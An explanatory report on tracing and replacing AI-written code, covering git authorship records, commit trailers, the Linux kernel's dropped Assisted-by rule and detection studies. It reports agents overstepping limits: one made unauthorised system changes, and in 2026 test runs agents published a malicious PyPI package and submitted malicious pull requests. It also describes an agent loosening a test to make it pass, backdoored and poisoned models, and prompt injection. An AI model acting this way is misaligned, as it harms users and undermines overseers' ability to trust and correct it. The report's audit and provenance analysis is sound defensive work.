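# Tracing, auditing and rebuilding AI-written code and documents

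## Why would anyone need to trace or replace what an AI has written?

When an organisation stops trusting an AI system, it needs to trace what the system wrote and perhaps replace it. AI-written software usually stays in use long after the session that produced it. Much of it comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human input. An artifact is anything an AI wrote that remains in use, whether source code, a test, a settings file, a script or a document. Its provenance is the record of who or what made it, when, and from what inputs.

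Suppose a company has relied on one model for three years. The model has written payment code, the backup scripts, most of the tests for both, and the manual that new staff read in their first week. Then the company learns that the model can't be trusted. An administrator can revoke its access in a few minutes, but the payment code it wrote will keep running unchanged.

Access to an AI model can be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported a six-month phase-out on classified networks, and that swapping one model for another would take minutes, though retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer. Ending the contract doesn't remove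 what people have already made with Claude. The Jerusalem Post, relaying Reuters, reported that Maven, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, uses prompts and workflows that its makers built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Stopping, finding and restoring trust

Revoking an AI's access only stops it from making further changes. Someone still has to find what it wrote or altered, then restore trust in what is left by deciding what to keep, repair or replace, with a reason for each decision. An audit examines existing artifacts for faults or planted harm and may leave them in place. A rollback returns to an earlier state. A clean rebuild discards the suspect system and recreates it from trusted sources.

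*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a small incident in which correcting an agent and repairing its damage were separate jobs. The agent had made unauthorised changes to the system it ran on. Eighteen hours later the clean-up looked finished, because the offending software package was gone and the agent had received a correction and acknowledged a new rule against modifying the system. But the clean-up had missed 107 directories of unwanted add-ons and a corrupted index file that no longer listed the 17 original ones. A full forensic review fixed both problems three days after the incident. That review covered one installation and a few days of damage, a much smaller search than one through three years of work across a company.

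Deleting suspect material can also make the search harder. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends first quarantining the material and recording what was derived from it, since a hasty repair can erase the evidence of what happened. The survey also warns that removing one object does not show that summaries, stored permissions, shared artifacts or outside systems are free of its influence. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a malicious add-on remains even after the model is replaced.

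### Reasons for a recall

The most alarming reason to trace and replace a model's work is the suspicion that the model, or someone who tampered with it, deliberately put weaknesses into code. Researchers have built models that do this. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites one that produces vulnerable code 95% of the time when a certain stylistic cue is present, yet loses under 5% on benchmarks that test whether code works. A team trying it on ordinary tasks would have found it competent. This model was built in a laboratory and is not evidence that any commercial model behaves this way, but it shows that a history of passing tests could not clear a model already under suspicion.

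A systematic defect can arise without sabotage. One model may write code for thousands of teams, so a mistake it tends to repeat can turn up wherever it was used. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tries to make models forget insecure code and calls to outdated functions. If this succeeded, it would improve the model's future code but leave the fault in code already written. Such defects are easier to find than sabotage, because engineers can search for the pattern once they know it.

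The same study also tries to make models forget copyrighted code, which suggests that a company may need to withdraw code that works perfectly because of a licensing problem. Such code would pass tests and security reviews, but the company's lawyers would still want to know where the text came from.

The model may also be sound but its surroundings compromised. Matsuoka describes how instructions in an email, a document or a plugin can redirect a clean model. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* cites an experiment in which a single poisoned sample in the reference material a model consulted led to vulnerabilities in 48% of the code it generated. Unlike the other cases, the hijacking of a tool may have a start date. If investigators can establish it, they have a last known-good point (the latest state they have reason to believe predates the problem) and can concentrate on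 what came after.

### What the 2026 test incidents show

Twice in the summer of 2026, an AI system produced harmful code that reached outsiders, both times during tests of hacking ability.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes the three incidents it found. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it collected. The prompt had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable.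 Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, though the company said it was in talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about an outside review.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar surprise in its August *Incident Report*. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or refuse. A human maintainer refused it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these results are weak evidence of how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

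In both cases the agent had been assigned to attack something. A recall for sabotage would assume that a model had hidden something harmful in code an employer asked it to write, and neither incident shows that. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no public record of the full scenario he analyses, in which a dormant implant in an agent system later triggers widespread destruction.

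The incidents are more informative about the clean-up. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there, and other agents in the test had already found and reused some of it. Anthropic, which had transcripts of the runs to search, identified all three of its incidents within a day of starting its review. A company that has used an agent for three years may have kept no transcripts.

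### The case for treating it as ordinary code

One reasonable view is that AI-written work needs no special system for tracing or replacing it. On this view, an engineer who asks for code, reads it and submits it is responsible for it, just as she would be for code she adapted from a textbook. When a programmer leaves for a competitor, the team keeps his code and fixes bugs as they appear. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, similarly describes Google's AI-generated code as "approved by engineers", and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review what Claude writes.

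Evidence on what later happens to such code gives this view some support. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, following each line for at least five months. With every pull request weighted equally, later changes had touched 34.5% of the human lines, 24.1% of those from assistants that work under a developer's supervision, such as GitHub Copilot, and 38.0% of those from Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous engineer. The reasons for the changes were similar, with bug fixes making up 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of those to human code.

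Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran this comparison 88 different ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. For Devin, the conclusion depended on the method. For the supervised assistants, the method changed the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction. The firmer finding is that most of the agents' lines were still unchanged when the study ended. That doesn't mean anyone had checked them, and a well-hidden weakness would survive at least as long as sound code.

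The ordinary-code view is weakest in its assumption that someone reads the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) considers it unlikely that all AI-generated code gets a thorough human review at the current volume, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck in its own work. An article on LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, describes a service that fails because of code an AI generated four months earlier. The code had passed its automated checks, but no one now on the team had ever read it. The article acknowledges that teams also used to lose knowledge of their code when an engineer left, but says this was the exception. Even if the person who submitted a change accepts the blame for it, they can't explain what it does if they never understood it.

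The case for treating AI-written code like any other code is strongest for ordinary bugs, which maintenance catches anyway, and weakest for deliberately planted harm, which reviewers may have missed.

### How much code is involved

Pichai said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its main codebase) as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies reported these figures themselves, and both sell AI coding tools.

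The figures also depend on what is counted. Pichai doesn't define "AI-generated". Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code, while the company's figure of over 80% covers lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic says its attribution method has gaps, and that other automatic tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had earlier cast doubt on the 90% claim.

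The last reported shares elsewhere were lower. Fortune (2026) gives about 30% for Microsoft, based on a statement from April 2025, and a similar figure for Salesforce. It also cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub. These figures are probably out of date, since AI's share at Google rose by half in about six months.

The company figures all describe new code, not the total code in use. If a firm with ten million lines adds another million in a year, three quarters of them written by AI, and deletes nothing, AI will have written 750,000 of its eleven million lines by the end of the year, or about 7%. That share can grow quickly, however. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer merges as much code in six months as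 in four years at the old pace. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, and it surely does. But the number of lines still matters for a recall, because somebody has to read them.

### How a program's history works

Finding an AI's work usually starts in the repository: the files that make up a program, together with the history of changes to them. Most teams keep that history with a version control system called git. A shop's invoicing program will do as an example. In March, Priya writes a line that adds 20% tax:

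`total = price * 1.2`

Priya saves the change as a commit, which records it with a date and a short message. Git stores two names with each commit, the author who wrote the change and the committer who put it into the repository. Here both names are Priya's.

In May a coding agent alters the line so that it rounds to the nearest cent:

`total = round(price * 1.2, 2)`

Priya approves the change and commits it. The history may now show the agent as author and Priya as committer. If the agent worked through her account, both fields may show her name. The only sign of the agent, if there is one, may then be a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message. In July, Tom renames `price` to `net` throughout the file.

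Now the shop stops trusting the agent and wants to know who wrote that line. Git's blame tool shows only the commit that last changed each line, which here is Tom's from July, even though the agent wrote the rounding and Priya wrote the tax rate. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research on this problem, in which blame by whole lines picked the wrong commit more often than blame by smaller pieces of text.

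Suppose the shop works it out anyway and decides to revert the agent's commit. A revert leaves the history intact and adds a new commit that reverses the old change. Git looks for the line as the agent left it, finds Tom's version, and reports a conflict that someone has to resolve by hand.

The program also relies on a package from a public registry to print invoices as PDFs. Outside code like this is called a dependency. The shop's history shows when Priya added the package but not who or what wrote its code.

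Finally, the till in the shop may not run Priya's text. Programmers read and edit source code. A build turns it into something a machine can run, often a binary, which is a file of machine instructions that people can't easily read. Reverting a line of source changes nothing on the till until someone builds and installs the program again. Even then, the result depends on the build tools. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) describes the computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration of this problem with a compiler, the program that translates source into binary. A malicious compiler can pass hidden code on to every later version of itself without leaving a trace in any source file. The shop could therefore read every line of its invoicing program's source and still not know for certain what the till is running.

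## What does version control record about AI authorship?

Git has no field for marking a change as AI-written. If a repository's history holds anything on the subject, it is because a person or a tool added a name or a line of text. In the invoicing shop, a careful record of the agent's change in May might look like this:

```
Author:  Priya Shah <priya@example.com>
Commit:  Priya Shah <priya@example.com>

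    Round invoice totals to the nearest cent

    Unrounded totals did not match the card terminal.

    Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.2
    Signed-off-by: Priya Shah <priya@example.com>
```

The names at the top are the author and committer, and the last two lines are trailers. Anyone who later distrusts model 4.2 can search the history for its name and find this commit. But if Priya had deleted the Assisted-by line before committing, the history would show a change by Priya alone. The label also applies to the whole commit, so if she fixed a second line by hand, the commit wouldn't show which edit was hers.

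### Author names and bot accounts

Git takes the author and committer from settings on the machine where someone makes the commit. It doesn't check them, so anyone can enter any name. When an agent commits from a developer's terminal, Git records the developer's name unless someone has configured it differently.

Agents that run on a vendor's servers usually have their own account on the site that hosts the code. Their work is the easiest to find, because an investigator can list everything the account submitted. The account identifies the product but not the model behind it, which the vendor may have changed several times. To narrow the list to one model, the investigator needs the vendor's records, or at least the dates it switched models.

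Many teams also use squash merges, which replace all the commits on a branch with a single new commit in the main history. If an agent made eleven commits and Priya made one, the main history gets one. GitHub normally names the person who opened the pull request as the author and lists the others as co-authors, but whoever performs the merge can edit that text first. GitHub keeps the original commits with the pull request, so an investigator can often recover them there, but an ordinary copy of the repository won't include them.

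### Trailers

The Signed-off-by trailer is a person's statement that they have the right to submit the code. Co-authored-by began as GitHub's way of crediting a second person, and some coding tools now add their own names with it. US law doesn't recognise an AI as an author, so the Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, a draft guide for its open-source projects, accepts a tag naming an AI only as a record of provenance. Assisted-by and Generated-by avoid the legal question by naming a tool without calling it an author.

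A developer, or an agent drafting the commit message, can add any of these labels, and removing one is just as easy until the commit is public. After that, an edit to the message will show up when compared with other people's copies, because it changes the identifier of that commit and of every commit that follows it. The risk of losing a label is therefore greatest before the merge.

A squash merge can accidentally lose trailers. Git's tools look for them only at the end of a message. When a merge combines several commit messages, an Assisted-by line from an early commit may land in the middle, where a plain text search will find it but a trailer search won't. If the team keeps only the pull request's title, the merged commit message won't include the line at all.

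| Record | Who writes it | Who can change or drop it | After a squash merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and committer | Git, from local settings | Anyone, before sharing the commit | New names replace the old ones |
| Bot account | The hosting site | Whoever sets up the agent can use a person's account instead | May remain as a co-author line |
| Signed-off-by | The submitter, and maintainers who pass the change on | Anyone who edits the message | Remains only if the new message includes it |
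| Co-authored-by | A person, editor or agent | Anyone who edits the message | GitHub usually carries it over |
| Assisted-by, Generated-by | A person or agent | Anyone who edits the message | Remains only if the new message includes it |
| Git notes | A person or tool | Anyone with write access, at any time | Stay with the old commits unless a tool copies them |
| Line-level records | The coding tool | Depends on where the tool keeps them | A tool has to recalculate them |
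| Session logs | The coding agent | Whoever controls the storage | Remain, but may point to commits missing from the main history |

### Records for individual lines

Git notes are comments that someone can attach to a commit without changing it. They suit corrections, such as when the shop learns in August that an agent wrote a commit in May. But someone can alter a note later just as easily. Git also leaves notes out of an ordinary download, so a new employee who copies the project won't get them without downloading them separately.

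An open-source tool called git-ai records authorship line by line in Git notes. Coding agents that support it report their edits as they work, and when the developer commits, git-ai saves a note matching ranges of lines to the agent session that produced them. It relies on these reports rather than guessing from the style of the code, so if a developer copies a function from a chatbot in a browser, git-ai counts those lines as the developer's own.

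Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a draft specification called Agent Trace in January 2026 to give records of AI authorship a common format. Each record covers one version of a file and lists ranges of lines, with the contributor to each range marked as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also hold the model's identifier and a link to the conversation. The specification lets each tool's developers choose where to store the records.

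Line-level records would have shown who wrote the rounding in May, but Tom's edit in July is a problem here too. The record for his version shows a human edit, so an investigator has to trace the line back through older versions to the agent's. Line-level attribution works best for code that nobody has edited since it was written.

### Session logs

The fullest record of an agent's work is usually its session log, which is stored outside git. The log can include the developer's request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, and the versions it tried and abandoned. These details can help explain why a change exists, which a commit trailer cannot do. Many coding agents save their logs on the developer's computer, where they last until a clean-up setting deletes them or the developer replaces the computer.

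For a recall, an AI-written summary is a poor substitute for full logs, though a team might prefer one because full logs are long and can contain passwords or customer data. Suppose an agent couldn't get a test to pass, so it loosened the test, and the summary reads "fixed rounding and updated tests". The summary is accurate but omits the decision an auditor would most want to see. If the agent itself is under suspicion, the auditor would also be relying on its own account of what it did.

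A commit message is weaker as independent evidence about code when the AI that wrote the code also drafted the message. In October 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and still leads its development, published a set of kernel changes he had made with Claude Code. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), he said the tool had produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the description, all under his direction. This disclosure is more useful than most commit trailers because it separates the tasks. It also shows that the tests and review came from the same tool as the code, so they are weaker as independent evidence too.

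### How the Linux kernel adopted a label

The best-documented argument over AI labels concerns the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel's sign-off rule grew out of a 2003 lawsuit in which the SCO Group alleged that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. At the time, kernel developers had no uniform way of recording who had submitted each piece of code and with what right. In 2004 Linus Torvalds introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence. A contributor agrees to it by adding a Signed-off-by line, and each maintainer who passes the change along adds another. These lines record the route the code took into the kernel and who was responsible for it at each stage.

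AI tools raised a new question about the certificate. Corbet (2025) traces the kernel's debate to a June 2025 talk by Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who had used a large language model (LLM) to generate a patch (a proposed change). After the project's annual Maintainers Summit that year, Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, wrote up what the meeting had agreed. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that he had promised to put something in writing but had not committed to enforcing it. Torvalds merged the document on February 10, 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and it shipped with kernel version 7.0.

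Under the new rules an AI agent must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the origin of code. The human submitter has to review everything the AI generated, make sure it meets the licence, sign off, and take full responsibility. AI help gets a separate trailer in this format:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The last two places in the tag were for optional analysis tools. The document's example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, where coccinelle and sparse are programs that look for faults in code. A change to the kernel's submission guide, *[PATCH] docs*, added a warning that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

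For a few months, the kernel project asked for the information that a recall of one model would need. But the document gave the purpose as tracking "the evolving role of AI in the development process", and by the summer several maintainers wanted to know how that was useful.

### The July dispute

On July 1, Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, complained that the kernel's history had begun to work as free advertising for AI companies. He asked what anyone gained from such detail, and wondered whether the plan was to publish statistics on the most popular model. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, since he thought most people outside the core group didn't bother with it. As a compromise he proposed a label with no product in it:

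`Assisted-by: LLM`

That would still warn a reviewer to take extra care, he argued.

The next day Jeff Layton, a kernel developer at Red Hat, posted a patch to remove the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the project's most senior maintainers, objected. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, quotes his reply in full. Kroah-Hartman didn't mind the advertising and said people could make up a name: "all I want is the 'signal' that someone is using a ...". He already found the tag useful for patches in his own parts of the kernel. If he suspected a contributor had left it out, he could ask, and a contributor who lied would be to blame for the lie.

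Theodore Ts'o objected to naming models because some developers might be using unreleased products whose names weren't public, as Carvalho Chehab (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation* records. This is a reasonable concern for an employee under a confidentiality agreement, but it is a problem for anyone planning a recall, because an unreleased model has had less outside testing than a public one and its output would be the hardest to identify.

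Others thought the label recorded the wrong information. Jori Koolstra suggested that a reviewer needs to know what the LLM did more than whether someone used one, in an exchange preserved in Stoakes (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*. Konstantin Ryabitsev later showed a label that would record this, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, and said it was easy to teach an agent to add it. Such a label would help an auditor decide which changes to read first, but it still wouldn't identify the model.

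On July 22, Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's shorter version for comment. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, was nervous about setting policy without a clear consensus. He also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter form would stop this.

That report matters more for tracing than the argument about advertising, because a contributor could follow the rule exactly and the permanent history would still have no label. An investigator therefore can't treat a missing tag as evidence that a contributor hid something or that a person wrote the code. Kernel developers send patches to public mailing lists, where the original email would still have the tag. Comparing those emails with the final commits could recover some of the tags the maintainer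 removed, but this would take a second search.

### The label's removal

The Linux kernel documentation briefly adopted the shorter form. A September 7 copy of its *AI Coding Assistants* has `Assisted-by: LLM`, with no place for an agent's name or a model version.

A month later the Maintainers Summit, meeting in Prague on October 8, agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans, relaying a report by the Linux news site LWN, says only about 10% of the changes in the 7.3 development cycle carried it. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew it but feared a backlash. Corbet told the meeting that the project should enforce the requirement or drop it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Levin posted a patch the next day to remove the tag, and that Kroah-Hartman, who had defended it in July, now supported removing it.

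Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer who runs the company Ideas on Board, wanted a policy in its place. He argued that a policy sets expectations even if some people ignore it, and that the kernel project has always had contributors who cheat and has always rejected their work. He also feared that without a rule, submitters would resist when a maintainer asked about AI. Torvalds replied on October 13 that if tools were a fair test of competence, Pinchart should stop using compilers and write his patches in assembler, a language one step above machine instructions. He said that kernel contributors were expected to understand what they submit, and that the project would not make rules against particular tools.

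Pinchart had asked for disclosure, but the reply is mostly an argument against prohibition. It also leaves out a difference between an LLM and a compiler. Everyone who compiles the same source with the same compiler and settings can expect much the same result, so users of a faulty compiler can install a fixed one and build again. Code written by an LLM can't be fixed this way, because that code is now the source, and a better model won't change it unless someone asks the model to revise it.

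By November 5, the Linux kernel documentation no longer included its attribution section, and its instructions for AI-assisted bug fixes no longer mentioned Assisted-by. AI sign-offs are still banned, and the human submitter still bears full responsibility.

Maintainers still want to hear how a contributor made a patch. The Summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the introductory email for a series of patches. That may be enough for reviewers, who need the information only until they accept or reject the work. But an investigator needs it years later, and cover letters normally stay in the mailing list's archive while the patches go into git. A single patch often has no cover letter.

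### What this does to a recall

Suppose that in 2028 someone discovers that one model habitually made a dangerous mistake in how it handled memory. For kernel commits from the first half of 2026, an investigator can search for the model's name:

`git log --grep='Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.2'`

The result will be incomplete, but it is a place to start. The same search misses commits that say only `Assisted-by: LLM`. The investigator can search for that shorter label, but the results will include every model's work, which is enough for a review of all AI-assisted work but not for a recall limited to one model. LWN counted 1,884 tagged changes in the 7.3 cycle. If all of them used the short form and the suspect model had helped with one in ten, someone would have to examine all 1,884 to find about 188.

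Dates help a little, because a model can't have written code before it existed. Contributors may also remember what they used, or have bills and logs that show it. For commits made after the rule ended, these outside sources and the mailing list are most of the remaining evidence.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile post on a personal blog, presents this as convenient for the project because, when serious defects turn up, nobody will readily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced them. The post is right about that difficulty, but the maintainers' own explanation, that hardly anyone used the tag, is sufficient without such a motive. The post also claims that losing the labels will make Linux's licence unenforceable in the US, since purely AI-generated work has no copyright there and the Copyright Office expects applicants to say which parts are human. This seems too strong, because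 the kernel contains decades of code from before LLMs, and a missing label in 2026 does not affect that code's copyright. A dispute over a recent, mostly AI-written file could be harder to win.

### What other projects ask for

The Apache Software Foundation's draft guidance takes the opposite approach to the kernel's. *Commit messages for AI-assisted code* treats the commit message as the primary record of provenance and recommends a Generated-by line that names the actual tool instead of a generic label. If AI played a significant part, the contributor should add an Apache-ai line explaining what the AI wrote and what the person wrote. One sample gives the kind of detail that would help an auditor, saying that the AI drafted the function signature and connection logic while the author wrote the error handling by hand.

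The guidance is unofficial, and no Apache project has to follow it. Its examples also show how hard it is to keep such records searchable. Two of its sample tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, let users choose between models from several companies, so the tool's name alone could leave the model unknown. In one sample, code from Copilot that a person then edited heavily has only an ordinary sentence and no Generated-by line, so a search for that trailer would miss it. The samples that do include the line put it above the description, where git's trailer tools don't search.

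Fedora, a Linux distribution, approved a policy in October 2025 that requires contributors to disclose AI use when a significant part of the contribution comes from a tool unchanged. They should disclose other uses where that might help, and needn't mention help with grammar and spelling. The policy recommends an Assisted-by trailer, but one of its examples is "generic LLM chatbot", which has the same drawback as the kernel's short form. The threshold is sensible for reviewers, but it allows a person to adjust AI-written code slightly and submit it without a label.

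Some projects ban AI code. iXBT's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) reports that System76 has banned AI content from its COSMIC desktop and that the operating system NetBSD has prohibited AI code since 2024. NetBSD presumes that LLM output is tainted, and nobody may add it without written approval from the core developers. The Linux distribution Gentoo also introduced a ban in 2024.

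A ban on AI-written code makes a recall unnecessary if everyone obeys it. If some contributors don't, the project will contain AI-written code with no labels to find it by, because labelling it would mean admitting to breaking the rules. A ban also covers only what contributors submit to that project, and the outside packages the project depends on may have different rules or none.

### When the editor adds the label

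When people have to label their own AI-written work, some of it goes unlabeled. Software can add the labels instead. Microsoft tried this in Visual Studio Code, its widely used code editor, and changed the default setting three times in under three weeks.

VS Code gained a setting in February 2026 that can list Copilot, the AI assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, as a co-author of a commit. *VS Code Copilot Co-Author*, an account by the security company Penligent based on Microsoft's release notes and public pull requests, describes the three options. "Off" adds nothing, "chatAndAgent" adds a co-author line for code from Copilot's chat or agent mode, and "all" also covers inline completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types. The release notes gave "off" as the default.

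On April 16 the developers merged a change that made "all" the default. Users who had never changed the setting could then find Copilot credited in their project's permanent history, even if it had only completed part of a line. Users objected that they hadn't been asked. Several reported that Copilot appeared as co-author even though they had disabled the editor's AI features or weren't using Copilot at all. These reports come from a discussion thread, and nobody has confirmed the cause. On April 27 the team narrowed the default to chat and agent edits, and on May 3 they changed it back to "off". The May 3 change also stopped the editor from tracking AI contributions when its AI features are disabled.

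An auditor should therefore be wary of Copilot trailers from that spring. Some may be false, and others may reflect a single accepted suggestion. The dates don't identify the affected commits exactly, because they are when the changes entered the editor's source code, and people install updates at different times. A missing trailer is also weak evidence that Copilot wasn't used, because the setting works only for commits made inside the editor. If a programmer used Copilot and then committed from the command line, the setting would not add a trailer.

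Penligent argues that a wrong label is worse than none, because it sends investigators after the wrong evidence. In a recall, whether that holds depends on the kind of error. A false AI label makes a reviewer spend some time on code that didn't need it, while a missing one can leave suspect code in place. But false labels also gave developers a reason to switch the feature off, which removes the true labels too.

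### What a signature proves

Git lets a developer sign a commit with a private cryptographic key, and this signature is harder to forge than a plain-text trailer. It covers the files, the message, the names and the link to the previous commit, so it no longer matches if anyone later changes any of these. Someone who trusts the key can be confident that its holder, or a program with access to it, submitted exactly this commit.

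The signature doesn't show who wrote the code. Priya's signature on a commit is equally valid whether she or an agent wrote all of it. An agent working in her terminal may even be able to sign with her key. Some keys are stored on a small device that she has to touch for each signature, which shows that a person was present but not that she had read anything. A valid signature doesn't show that the trailers are true either. If Priya signs a commit without the Assisted-by line, the line can't be added later without invalidating her signature.

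A squash merge doesn't carry over the developers' signatures, which remain on the original commits. The new commit needs a new signature, and when someone squashes on GitHub's website, GitHub signs it with its own key. That signature shows the merge went through GitHub.

A company could give each agent its own account and key, so that signatures distinguish what agents submit from what people do. It would still have to record which model each agent was using on a given day. Penligent recommends backing up trailers with signed commits, review records, test logs and traces of what the tool did, and suggests that a commit can include a pointer to an internal record of the session. If the company stores that record where neither the developer nor the agent can alter it, an investigator could trace a suspect line to its commit, and from there to the model, the request and the person who approved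 the result. The company has to set this up before the code is written, and it would not help trace code that people paste in from elsewhere.

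## Can unlabelled AI-written code be identified afterwards?

Investigators can identify only some unlabelled AI-written code, and they make many mistakes. If nobody recorded an agent's involvement, they can look for habits typical of agents, such as unusually long commit messages. In October 2026, researchers used 2.7 million commits to test software that looks for such habits. The best detector missed half of the agents' commits, and two out of three commits it flagged appeared to be written by people.

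### How much AI-written work has a label

Counting labels gives a minimum for AI use. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found visible signs of AI authorship in 1,945 (8.4%) of 23,237 pull requests from 48 open-source projects. The signs included "generated with" statements, AI co-author lines and the accounts of coding agents. They appeared in 342 of the 497 pull requests (68.8%) sampled from one project, the database ClickHouse. Without ClickHouse, the overall rate falls to 7.0%. ClickHouse's developers may use AI more than developers on the other projects, but some of the gap probably comes from projects where people remove the labels or never include them. Gao and colleagues chose projects to cover different kinds of software and governance, so 8.4% isn't an estimate for open source as a whole.

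*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) reports a higher figure from a very different sample. It classified 14,300 GitHub commits and found that 29.5% openly credited an AI tool. The share of all AI-assisted commits that developers label could be higher or lower than this, because of how the sample was collected. Kraishan searched for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "AI generated", so the sample misses most commits whose authors used AI without saying so, which makes labelling look more common than it is. But 64.8% of the sample mentions a tool without crediting it, as in "add Copilot support". Many of those commits may involve no AI help, and counting them would make labelling look less common than it is.

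The same study found explicit credit in 80.5% of the commits that mentioned Claude and 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. Kraishan attributes the difference to the tools' users having different cultures. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code adds a credit line unless the user changes the setting, while Copilot's suggestions in an editor usually leave no record. Kraishan also describes a minimum of 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) for each project, but 92.8% of the commits in the paper's table are from projects with fewer.

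*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,065 commits in 203 student repositories from three years of a device-design course at Cornell Tech. It found no agent trailers in any year, although the course required students to disclose AI use. Few coding agents existed in 2022, but in 2025, 66% of the active repositories named an AI tool in a README, the document that introduces a project, and 42% credited a tool with a specific piece of work. The 66% may overstate help with coding, because some of the named tools, such as the language model Llama, can run inside the devices the students were building. Even so, a search for agent trailers would have found none of the work that students credited to AI in their READMEs.

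None of these researchers could say how much AI work they had missed, but the developers of one project can, because AI sessions generated all 2,778 of its commits. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes the project, a computer-checked proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory. Agent accounts made 464 of the commits, and another 324 named an agent as co-author, so labels covered 788, or 28.4%. The other 1,990 looked like people's work because early sessions ran on developers' machines and used whatever name git already had. The team set up agent accounts and co-author lines only later.

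An investigator can also miss labels by looking in the wrong place. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but only 28,154 of these (3.3%) came from its bot account. Text in commit messages revealed most of the rest. For OpenAI's Codex, the search found only 843 commits, while a separate dataset listed 814,522 of its pull requests. They attribute the difference to squash merges. Settings files such as `CLAUDE.md` can show that a project prepared to use an agent, but not which lines the agent wrote.

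Even researchers' collections of "human" work contain AI contributions. The public dataset AIDev separates pull requests by agents from those by people. Rahman and colleagues sampled 200 from the human group and estimated that 5.5% contained evidence that an AI tool had written the code or the description, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 8.9%. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found a similar rate of at least 5% in the same dataset. Both counts include only pull requests that contained signs of AI use.

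### How the detection test worked

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) asked what an investigator could do without any labels. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories, covering five agents: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. The commits came from three 15-month periods, the first before AI coding assistants existed and the last from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were widely available.

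The researchers first used bot accounts and co-author trailers to decide which commits came from agents. They then deleted lines that credited an agent or linked to a tool, replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder, and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's using what was left. They tested each detector on repositories it hadn't seen in training, because otherwise it might learn which projects use agents heavily and flag every commit from them.

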